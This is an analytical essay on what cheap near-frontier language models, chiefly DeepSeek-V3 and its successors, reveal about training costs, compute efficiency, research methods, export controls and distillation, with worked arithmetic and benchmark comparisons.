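# What low-cost near-frontier AI models show about spending, research efficiency and distillation

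## The DeepSeek-V3 figures and how to read them

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and solve problems. The strongest models, called the frontier, come from a few American companies that spend more on computing than almost anyone else. Since late 2024, several laboratories, most of them Chinese and all with far fewer chips, have released models that score close to the frontier on standard tests. If a small budget can nearly match a large one, spending matters less than the leading companies' plans assume. But spending may matter as much as before if the small budgets are larger than they appear, or if the cheap models depend on the expensive ones.

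DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known of these models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it for anyone to download on 26 December 2024 and put its training cost at $5.576 million. The programmer Simon Willison called the cost by far the most interesting detail of the release, and pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, had needed eleven times as much chip time. Leading AI companies had cited much larger sums. Lyons (2025), in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI, asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, replied that it had cost more, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of $100 million for current models and about $1 billion for some then in training.

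Investors reacted a month after DeepSeek published its V3 paper. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released a second model, R1, built on V3, and on 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost half a trillion dollars of market value. Lyons says the V3 paper's cost table played "a key role" in the fall.

### The price of the final training run

Anyone can redo the multiplication behind the $5.576 million. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and V3 read 14.8 trillion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens. That comes to about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for one hour. So the main stage of training took

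14.8 × 180,000 ≈ 2,664,000 GPU-hours.

DeepSeek spent another 124,000 GPU-hours on extending the length of text the model can handle at once and on the later stages of training, bringing the total to 2,788,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5,576,000. The dollar figure is less certain than the GPU-hour count because DeepSeek assumed the price. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

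The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek itself stated that the sum leaves out experiment compute (earlier trials, comparisons and abandoned runs), and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* stressed this within weeks. Altman and Amodei, as Lyons quotes them, did not define what their figures cover, so the popular comparison of $5.6 million with $100 million may compare the cost of one training run with the cost of a model's whole development.

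The comparison with Meta is fairer because both figures are GPU-hours for a training run. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours. Meta used Nvidia's H100 chip, while DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 altered for sale in China. Nvidia slowed the links between chips but not the arithmetic used in AI training, so an hour on one chip is roughly equivalent to an hour on the other.

### From GPU-hours to training compute

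GPU-hours depend on the chip and on how busy its owner keeps it. To compare models across chips, researchers count training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training. A rule of thumb gives it closely enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

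The word "active" matters because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, one that uses only some of its parameters for each token. *How DeepSeek Did It* explains the design in plain terms: each such layer holds a group of small networks, the experts, and a routing module learns to choose which of them to use. V3 has 256 of these experts per layer and sends each token to 8 of them, plus one shared expert that handles every token. The whole model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The idle ones take up memory and cost almost no arithmetic. Hence

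6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek's engineers later published a slightly fuller count in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They report that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Because the two models' training texts were similar in size, this tenfold difference, rather than waste by Meta, accounts for most of the elevenfold gap in GPU-hours. It still needs explaining how V3 came out ahead on benchmarks with a tenth of the arithmetic per token.

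Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the run. One way to test this is to calculate how fast the chips must have worked. The main stage took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, and dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time in seconds gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion, which they reported as 38.9% of the H800's maximum with 16-bit numbers, so the maximum is near 989 trillion. The reported run thus needs about a third of the maximum, an ordinary rate for large training runs. Most of the difference between 340 and 385 comes from the rule of thumb of 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion operations per token, which ignores attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. Using 250 billion instead gives 386 trillion operations per second. The engineers also recorded 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace 14.8 trillion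 tokens take 54 days, which matches the time 2,048 chips need to complete 2,664,000 GPU-hours.

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar check soon after R1 came out and got 23% of the ceiling. It used the ceiling for 8-bit numbers, a less precise but faster format in which DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic, on another version of the H800. The speed is the same in both calculations. Epoch AI's analyst found DeepSeek's cost figures "if anything high" for a model of this design, and attributed this to the traffic between chips. Most experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between them. Without shortcuts, one leg of that traffic alone would have taken more than 11 days of the run.

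All this shows that the figures are consistent with one another and with what the hardware can do, but it is not an audit. The model is public, so outsiders can count its parameters, as Epoch AI did. Only DeepSeek has reported the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, though Epoch AI thought it was in line with other models of that scale. If the true number were twice as large, the run would have cost about $11 million, and the public reaction would have been much the same.

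Compute efficiency is the capability that a model reaches per unit of training compute. The compute factor is how many times more compute the less efficient of two methods would need to reach the same score as the other. For example, Epoch AI compared V3 with Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model. Llama 3 70B used around twice V3's training compute and scored well below it, so V3's compute factor over it must be more than two. Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage to design improvements that the Llama model lacked and, with less confidence, to better data.

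### Pre-training, post-training and distillation

DeepSeek used the 14.8 trillion tokens for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This stage took over 95% of V3's reported hours. Post-training then makes the model useful. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on a small set of good example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns to favor the kinds that score well.

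R1 shows how reinforcement learning works in detail. As *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's paper on the model, sets out, the researchers gave V3's pre-trained version mathematics, coding and logic problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions. A simple rule gave each solution a reward r, for a correct answer and for the right format, and the training procedure then compared each solution with its siblings:

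advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the format is always right and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. Each correct solution then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. The model needs no worked solutions to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an experimental version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, through this procedure alone. This worked only because pre-training had already produced a model that got some answers right. If all 16 solutions fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

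Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Arguments about DeepSeek often confuse two senses of the word. In the strict sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full output probabilities. If the teacher gives 60% to one next word, 25% to another and a tiny probability to each of thousands more, the student learns to do the same. This provides a great deal of information per token, but it requires access that companies seldom give to outsiders. In the loose sense, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, which any paying customer can collect. DeepSeek used its own models as teachers when it distilled smaller models from R1 and when it transferred reasoning ability from the R1 series to V3 during V3's post-training. (V3 was released first, but an early R1 already existed inside the company.) There is a separate dispute over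 whether DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs, which would be distillation in the loose sense.

### How capability scores work

Saying that a cheap model is "close" to the frontier requires a measure of capability. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, is a poor one. Benchmarks go stale once every good model passes them, and two models may not have sat the same ones. Composite scores get round this by borrowing from school examinations, where item response theory puts the ability of students and the difficulty of questions on one scale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the American government body that tests AI models, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

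p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability p that it solves the task is 50%. This probability rises with ability along an S-shaped curve. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of which models solved which tasks. A model can earn a high score without taking every test, because the method accounts for how hard its tests were.

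CAISI scales its scores so that a 200-point lead triples a model's odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, a lead of 200 points raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 and the probability from 50% to 75%. Another 200 points raise the probability to 90%, and 200 more to about 96%. The news site Digital Today reported that 200 points make a task three times more likely to be solved, which is impossible when the weaker model already solves it half the time. Near the top of a benchmark, a small gap in percentages can mean a real difference in ability, since a model that scores 98% has about twice the odds of one that scores 96%.

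Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, work with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

with C for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty, and α for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit fixes only relative positions, because shifting every C and D by the same amount, or stretching the scale and shrinking α to match, predicts exactly the same scores. Someone has to choose a zero and a unit, and as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes, that choice is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set one easy benchmark's difficulty to zero, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's running version of the same method, puts GPT-5 at 150. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic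 papers test AI, the index fixes that point and a second one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and places all other models relative to the two.

Evaluators often convert a gap in points into time, because the points mean little to most readers. The capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level and a follower reaching it. Ho and colleagues found the frontier rising by about 0.55 of their units a year, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67, so a model 0.2 units behind is about four or five months behind. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. If a level that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year takes 1 × 10²⁴ the next, catch-up progress has been threefold.

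A single number cannot capture everything a model can do, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. In their data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on an image benchmark, which they read as weak evidence that Anthropic had focused on coding. Optimizing for the benchmarks themselves is a bigger problem, because a model's scores then rise faster than its ability. The remedy is a held-out benchmark, whose questions the developer could not have seen or tuned for. CAISI's suite included two, one of which was PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built itself and kept private.

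### The natural experiment

The cleanest way to learn what compute contributes would be to give identical research teams different numbers of chips and see what they build, but no one will pay for that at the frontier. The next best thing is a natural experiment, in which outside events rather than a researcher change an input for some subjects but not others. Economists use this method when one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbour does not.

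American export controls look like such an event. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that, "for regulatory compliance", the H800's links within a server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the original chip's 900. They had designed a network that could join up to 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over 2,000. Meta was training on more than 16,000. DeepSeek's cluster was small because of these restrictions, not because its researchers thought a small one would be enough. If they had chosen its size for that reason, it would reflect their methods as much as their means, and the comparison would be much less useful.

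The reasoning from there is short. Call laboratories compute-poor and compute-rich when their total compute differs about tenfold. If a compute-poor laboratory reaches the same score with a tenth of the training compute, its compute factor over its rival is ten, by definition. Something has to account for the ten. The comparison is a rough one, since laboratories differ in much besides their chips, but it has the merit of having been repeated. Four later models extend the series:

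- R1, January 2025: DeepSeek's reasoning model, which it made from V3 mainly by reinforcement learning.
- Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025: an open reasoning model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company.
- DeepSeek-V4, April 2026: its Pro version was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested up to then.
- Kimi K3, July 2026: a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, by the account on Moonshot's Kimi site. Moonshot also claimed performance approaching that of Anthropic's Fable, as The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported.

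V3 remains the best documented of the large training runs. For Kimi K3, outsiders can only guess at the total compute, because Moonshot did not publish the number of training tokens, the GPU-hours, or the number and type of chips. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on the model's pre-training, gives about 104 billion active parameters, which implies roughly 625 billion operations per token, nearly three times V3's figure.

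Liu (2026), in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, reported that Kimi K3 had revived the doubts V3 raised about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, though analysts still expected demand for compute to rise. There are four competing explanations for these low-cost models. Better research may substitute for compute. The low costs may simply reflect the ordinary yearly fall in costs. Compute may still determine who leads, with the followers further behind or better equipped than they appear. Or the low-cost models may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones.

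## The view that better research can replace compute

People who credit DeepSeek's research tend to claim both that its methods get more out of each chip and that DeepSeek invented them because it could not get more chips. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder and chief executive, argued along these lines in a July 2024 interview, five months before V3 came out, which ChinaTalk translated and annotated as *Deepseek*. Most Chinese companies were then copying the structure of Meta's Llama models. Liang thought this reasonable for a company that wanted products quickly, but he said DeepSeek wanted artificial general intelligence and so had to find new structures that would give "stronger model capability with limited resources". He added that money had never been the problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Zhao and other DeepSeek engineers later made a similar case in print, writing that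 designing a model around its hardware can make large-scale training affordable, "leveling the playing field for smaller teams".

Liang also estimated in mid-2024 that the best Chinese models needed four times the computing power of the best foreign ones. Weaker structure and training methods doubled the requirement, and learning less from their data doubled it again. So he saw efficiency research as a way of catching up.

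By 2026 the claim had become much bolder. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported minutes of an investor meeting, according to which DeepSeek achieved results comparable to the leading American companies' with about a twentieth of their computing power. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg had not verified online posts about the meeting, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek was also 12 to 18 months behind, according to the minutes, so "comparable" presumably means comparable to models a year or more old. In the same minutes, Liang attributes the whole gap with the United States to computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the view that research can replace it.

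### What each V3 method saves

Only one of V3's main methods greatly reduces the amount of calculation in pre-training. The others save memory or time, or make the model slightly more capable for the same amount of training, and some help mainly when people use the finished model.

Multi-head latent attention is a saving in use. When a model writes, it relates each new token to every earlier one. To avoid repeating work, it keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries its content. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token and can fill a chip's memory. V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads that run the attention step in parallel, and every head needs its own keys and values of 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would have to store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores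 one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values for all the heads, and another 64 numbers for the token's position. At two bytes per number, the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) give

(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token,

which is exactly the figure of 70 kilobytes that Zhao and colleagues report. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes, even though its heads already share keys and values in groups. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes against 52. The same chips can therefore serve more users at once, but pre-training does not use this cache and gains little from the change. Liang told his interviewer that the idea came from a young researcher who had been surveying how attention designs evolved, and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

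V3 needs less arithmetic because of its experts. It has many small ones, while older mixture-of-experts models have a few large ones. Running 8 experts out of 256 takes the same amount of computation as running 2 out of 64 that are each four times the size. But there are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256 and only 2,016 ways to choose 2 from 64, so V3 can fit its combination of experts to the token much more closely.

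In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may favor a few experts, leaving the others poorly trained and the chips that hold them idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, which interferes with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias. After every training step, the bias of an overloaded expert drops by 0.001 and that of an underused one rises by the same amount. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their answers get. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a 229-billion-parameter model, and the bias method did better on eight of ten tests. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 40.2 to 46.3, while those on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

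Spreading experts over many chips creates heavy traffic between them, and the way DeepSeek handled that traffic is the best evidence that scarcity drove its innovations. Tensor parallelism, a common practice, splits single layers across the chips of one server and requires fast links between them. Export rules had slowed those links on the H800, so DeepSeek avoided the practice in training. The network between servers was slower still. A token with its eight experts on eight different servers would have had to cross that network eight times, so DeepSeek limited each token to four servers and used the faster internal links to pass it on from there. Even then, communication would have taken about as long as computation, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduler, DualPipe, that computes on one batch of data while another is in transit. DeepSeek later dropped the four-server limit for V4, which suggests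 that the limit was more a workaround for the hardware than an improvement in its own right.

Training with 8-bit numbers makes each operation faster without reducing the number of operations. 8-bit numbers take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and in theory run at twice the speed. But 8 bits can represent few distinct values. When a large group of numbers shares one scale, a single unusually big number stretches it, and the small numbers lose most of their precision. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for every 128 values passing through the network and for every 128 × 128 block of parameters. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products, so a sum of 4,096 of them could be off by nearly 2%. Its engineers fixed this by moving the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on models of about 16 billion and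 230 billion parameters, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

With multi-token prediction, V3 learns to predict the next token and the one after it, so it gets more training signal from the same text. DeepSeek also tested this on a 229-billion-parameter model. The HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 53.7 and the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 72.3 to 74.0, while the MMLU score fell by about a point. After training, DeepSeek can discard the extra part or use it to guess a token ahead. According to Zhao and colleagues, the main model accepts 80% to 90% of these guesses, so it writes 1.8 times as fast.

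R1's reinforcement-learning method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score, and it rewards answers that beat the prediction. GRPO instead compares each answer with the average score of a group of answers to the same question, so nobody has to train or store the second network. However, the model has to write a great many answers, and Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generation a critical bottleneck in this kind of training. The compact cache and the guessed tokens speed up generation, so they mattered for R1 even though they do little to cut the cost of pre-training.

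None of this amounts to a new kind of model. Mu-ming Poo, a Chinese neuroscientist, praised R1 for combining known methods cleverly but did not count it as an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1", in comments that CSET, a Georgetown University research center, published in English. Liang had similarly called the innovations in V2, V3's predecessor, "quite ordinary" by American standards. Originality hardly matters to the question of cost, which depends on how much compute the combination saves. Measuring that saving requires comparing V3 with another model.

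### V3 against Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's largest open model is the usual choice. Its 30.84 million GPU-hours are 11.1 times V3's 2.788 million, and the ratio of total training compute is nearly the same. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it needed

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about 11.5 times V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Since the two ratios nearly agree, nearly all of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. Even with 8-bit numbers and DualPipe, DeepSeek got no more computation out of each GPU-hour than Meta did. Without them, though, the traffic between experts would have cancelled much of the saving. A laboratory that copied only the 8-bit arithmetic should expect far less than an elevenfold gain.

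V3 achieved this saving while outperforming Llama on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek ran. DeepSeek tested the base models, which have only been through pre-training, on 32 benchmarks under the same conditions. V3 won 20, Llama won six, and the other six were within 0.3 points, which DeepSeek treats as a tie. V3's leads were large in mathematics and programming, where it scored 61.6 against Llama's 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 65.2 against 54.9 on HumanEval.

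One of Llama's few wins over V3 was in predicting ordinary text, the task models are trained on in pre-training. On the Pile, a large mixed collection of writing, Llama scored 0.542 bits per byte and V3 scored 0.548, where lower is better. V3 therefore roughly matched Llama at this basic task with only a tenth of the arithmetic, but did not beat it. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text after V2, which probably explains a good part of V3's lead in those subjects.

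Qwen2.5 72B, a third model in the same comparison, supports this reading. Made by the Chinese company Alibaba, it uses all its parameters for every token, as Llama does, but needs about a sixth of Llama's arithmetic per token. It predicts ordinary text much worse than Llama, at 0.638 bits per byte, but beat Llama on MATH by five points, so DeepSeek's architecture was evidently not necessary to beat Llama at mathematics. Liang had also judged Llama's structure to be about two generations behind the best in training efficiency and running cost. DeepSeek's roughly tenfold advantage over Llama in compute efficiency is therefore well supported, but it does not imply the same advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their methods secret.

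### V4-Flash against DeepSeek's own earlier model

Comparing two models from one laboratory gets rid of some of these differences. The company is the same, the later training text builds on the earlier, and one team runs all the tests. *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's 2026 report on its next generation, allows such a comparison. The smaller of its two models, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives its training text as 32 trillion tokens. Its pre-training took

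6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about three-quarters of V3's.

DeepSeek compared V4-Flash's base model with V3.2-Base, a later model of the same dimensions as V3. V3.2-Base has 37 billion active parameters, so it could have used less compute than V4-Flash only if it had trained on fewer than about 11 trillion tokens, and V3 had already trained on 14.8 trillion. V4-Flash's base model won 17 of the 24 tests, lost six and tied one. It did best on factual knowledge and long documents. For example, it scored 33.9 to V3.2-Base's 27.1 on a test of recalled facts, and 44.7 to 40.2 on the only long-document test. It did worse on some of the harder technical tests, scoring 56.8 to 63.9 on BigCodeBench, a practical programming test, and 57.4 to 60.5 on MATH. V4-Flash therefore improved on V3.2-Base overall with less compute, but the gains were uneven and DeepSeek ran the tests itself.

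Three design changes are discussed most. The largest, compressed attention, mainly reduces the computation and memory needed to run the model. The model's layers alternate between two methods. One merges every four tokens into a single entry of the KV cache, and each new token attends to only the 512 most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and each new token attends to all the entries. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens available uncompressed, since these usually matter most. When V4-Flash handles a text of a million tokens, it needs 10% of the arithmetic per new token and 7% of the cache that V3.2 needs. Pre-training benefits much less, because DeepSeek began it with sequences of only about 4,000 tokens. At that length, attention accounted for only about a tenth of V3's arithmetic.

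Muon, by contrast, saves compute in training. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. A raw correction to a matrix of parameters is often large in a few directions and very small in the others. Muon evens out these sizes before applying the correction, and DeepSeek adopted it because it made training converge faster and more stably.

Constrained hyper-connections are meant to improve a model with almost no extra compute. In an ordinary language model, each layer adds its output to a running state that passes through the whole network. Hyper-connections keep four such states side by side and let the model learn how to mix them. Without limits, this mixing can amplify the signal at every layer, and a gain of just 10% per layer grows more than 300-fold over 61 layers. DeepSeek prevented this by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and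 each row and column of them to sum to one, so that mixing can only average the states.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from these designs, because DeepSeek credits architecture, better data and training methods together. DeepSeek also trained V4-Flash on more than twice as much text as V3, with about a third of the active parameters, so it used a similar amount of training compute but put more of it into data and less into model size. A laboratory with plenty of compute could already do the same if it had 32 trillion tokens of good text.

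V4-Pro, the larger model in the same report, shows that extra compute still improves results when the methods are equally good. It has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, for a total of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times V4-Flash's. It scored 62.6 on the test of recalled facts, against V4-Flash's 33.9, and 64.5 on MATH, against 57.4. Some of the gain in factual knowledge must come from its much larger number of total parameters, since a model stores what it learns in its parameters. DeepSeek's engineers had every efficiency method available to them and still used three times V3's compute for their best model.

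The shortage of compute also set back DeepSeek's research. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr of a serious training failure in mid-2025, while DeepSeek was adapting its software to different chips. The company also postponed training models to generate images and other media, mainly for lack of compute and cash. It ended up training V4 on Nvidia chips anyway. The months spent switching hardware are evidence against the idea that constraints help invention. DeepSeek did useful engineering in 2024 to work around the H800's slow links, but the shortage a year later seems mostly to have delayed its work.

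### Do the best methods need large-scale compute?

Even if DeepSeek's methods are as good as they look, they may not replace compute, because a method may help only in large models. A laboratory would then need a lot of compute to discover that the method works and a lot more to benefit from it, so research would complement compute rather than replace it.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to find out which methods depend on scale for their benefit. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it does little or even harm in small models but helps a great deal in large ones. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the same as the compute factor.

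They first used published results to estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer (the architecture behind current language models), 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts designs, and about 5 to 7 for sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens. They classed all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods brought gains of less than 2. They then trained small models of their own, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each, and recorded how many steps each variant took to match the ordinary model's final error. A gain of 2 means the variant took half as many steps.

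| Method | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps signals at a steady size | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the distance between tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Arranges attention to suit the chip's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three above | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares one set of keys and values among all heads | 0.67 | 0.93 |
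| Sparse attention | Skips most earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

In the essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the study's authors, concludes that because the most effective methods in DeepSeek's V3 were compute-dependent, export controls should slow the search for more of them. He suggests that such methods account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far.

The experiments are too small to support that conclusion. They compare two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two, and the larger has roughly a three-hundredth of V3's active parameters. As the model grew, the compute-dependent methods improved only to about break-even, while the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 to 1.8, which doesn't fit that label. The table's gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong. Sparse attention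 reached a lower error than the ordinary model, 3.418 against 3.542, so by the study's definition its gain should be at least 1. Correcting the figure would help the study's argument.

The experiments did not test mixture-of-experts, the method that matters most for V3, because the models were too small for it. The upper estimate of 11 is the ratio of Llama's GPU-hours to V3's, which attributes every difference between the two models to mixture-of-experts. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider 7 more reliable. That figure comes from Google's Switch Transformer, where researchers held the arithmetic per token constant. Sanderson and colleagues also cite an early DeepSeek model of 16 billion parameters that matched Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a factor of 2.5. These figures are consistent with a gain that grows with scale, but also with one that is already useful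 in a modest model.

The gain of 20 for the transformer comes from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The smaller version in that paper took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, which is a millionth of V3's training compute and would take one of DeepSeek's H800s less than three hours. Every laboratory discussed here long ago passed the "large scale" needed to show the transformer's advantage. Since the transformer also accounts for much of Josephson's 99%, his figure is weak evidence about whether a laboratory with little compute can find the next big method.

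The researcher Tom Davidson raised a related objection, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson answered that "small" at a leading laboratory now means dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. DeepSeek's trials suggest that both are partly right. It tested multi-token prediction and its new expert-balancing method on models with 2.4 and 20.9 billion active parameters, and both methods improved most scores at both sizes. The larger test of multi-token prediction used 540 billion tokens, or 6.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is 2% of the final run. At V3's speed that is about 55,000 GPU-hours, which would take a little over a day on DeepSeek's cluster and cost about $110,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Each comparison also needs a run without the new method, which brings the total to about $220,000. A company with 2,000 chips can easily afford that, but it is far more than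 most universities can spend.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It catalogues past innovations and calculates what share of them would have been possible under various limits on compute. It concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that the hardware already in rival states is likely sufficient for current algorithmic innovation. But a laboratory with enough chips to test one idea may not have enough to test fifty. Sanderson and colleagues note that a laboratory with more compute can search more widely even for methods that work at small scale, and can automate more of the search. If so, a laboratory with little compute can still invent new methods but must choose its experiments well, and DeepSeek may have chosen unusually well.

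## The view that the low cost was on trend

DeepSeek's low cost could be unremarkable even if its methods were good, provided costs were falling at about the same rate at all the leading laboratories. Amodei argued this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published within two days of Nvidia's fall. He wrote that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older for a good deal less money, but that the savings were far smaller than people were claiming.

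Amodei bases his argument on compute factors, which he calls compute multipliers. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds new ones, most of them about 1.2x, some about 2x and a very few about 10x. These gains compound, so the cost of any given capability keeps falling. In 2020 his team estimated the combined gain at 1.68x a year, a figure that left out hardware and running efficiency. He thought progress had sped up a good deal since then, and guessed that the rate was now "maybe ~4x/year".

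The trade news site Data Center Dynamics quotes the sum he then did. At fourfold a year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less than they did. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than both by about a factor of 2 "on the scaling curve", meaning that the American companies could have matched it with about half their spending. The two factors multiply:

4 × 2 = 8.

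An eightfold saving would therefore be "totally normal, totally 'on trend'".

Amodei did not publish Sonnet's exact training cost, which would settle the matter, but said it was a few tens of millions of dollars. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no cheaper than his trend predicts. Most readings of "a few tens of millions" fall below $45 million. But this result depends on a factor of 2 for V3 being the weaker model, which is Amodei's own judgment of a competitor's product. Without that factor, the threshold drops to $22 million, and V3 was probably cheaper than the trend predicts. Epoch AI lists V3 at 57.0 and Sonnet at 56.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Those scores show no twofold deficit, though Amodei maintained that Sonnet was well ahead on many other tests.

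He also had reasons to play the model down, since he runs a rival company and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. In a later interview with ChinaTalk he said that people had "missed many of the previous steps" and noticed the falling costs only when a Chinese company was involved. He may well be right about that, but whether V3 was on trend depends on what the trend was, and researchers' estimates of it differ by a factor of about 20.

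### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

Amodei's fourfold is an estimate of catch-up progress, though in dollars, while most researchers count training compute. The lowest of the well-known estimates is about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from a standard collection of news articles. They started from a known regularity, that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model and its training text grow:

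error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. They then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if N and D were larger than they are, by a percentage that compounds every year. The fit gives the percentage. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. Their 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to anything from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

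The study covers only pre-training and ends before most of the models relevant here. It also cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text. Ho and colleagues warned against applying the method to short periods, and using it to judge V3 means applying it to a short period.

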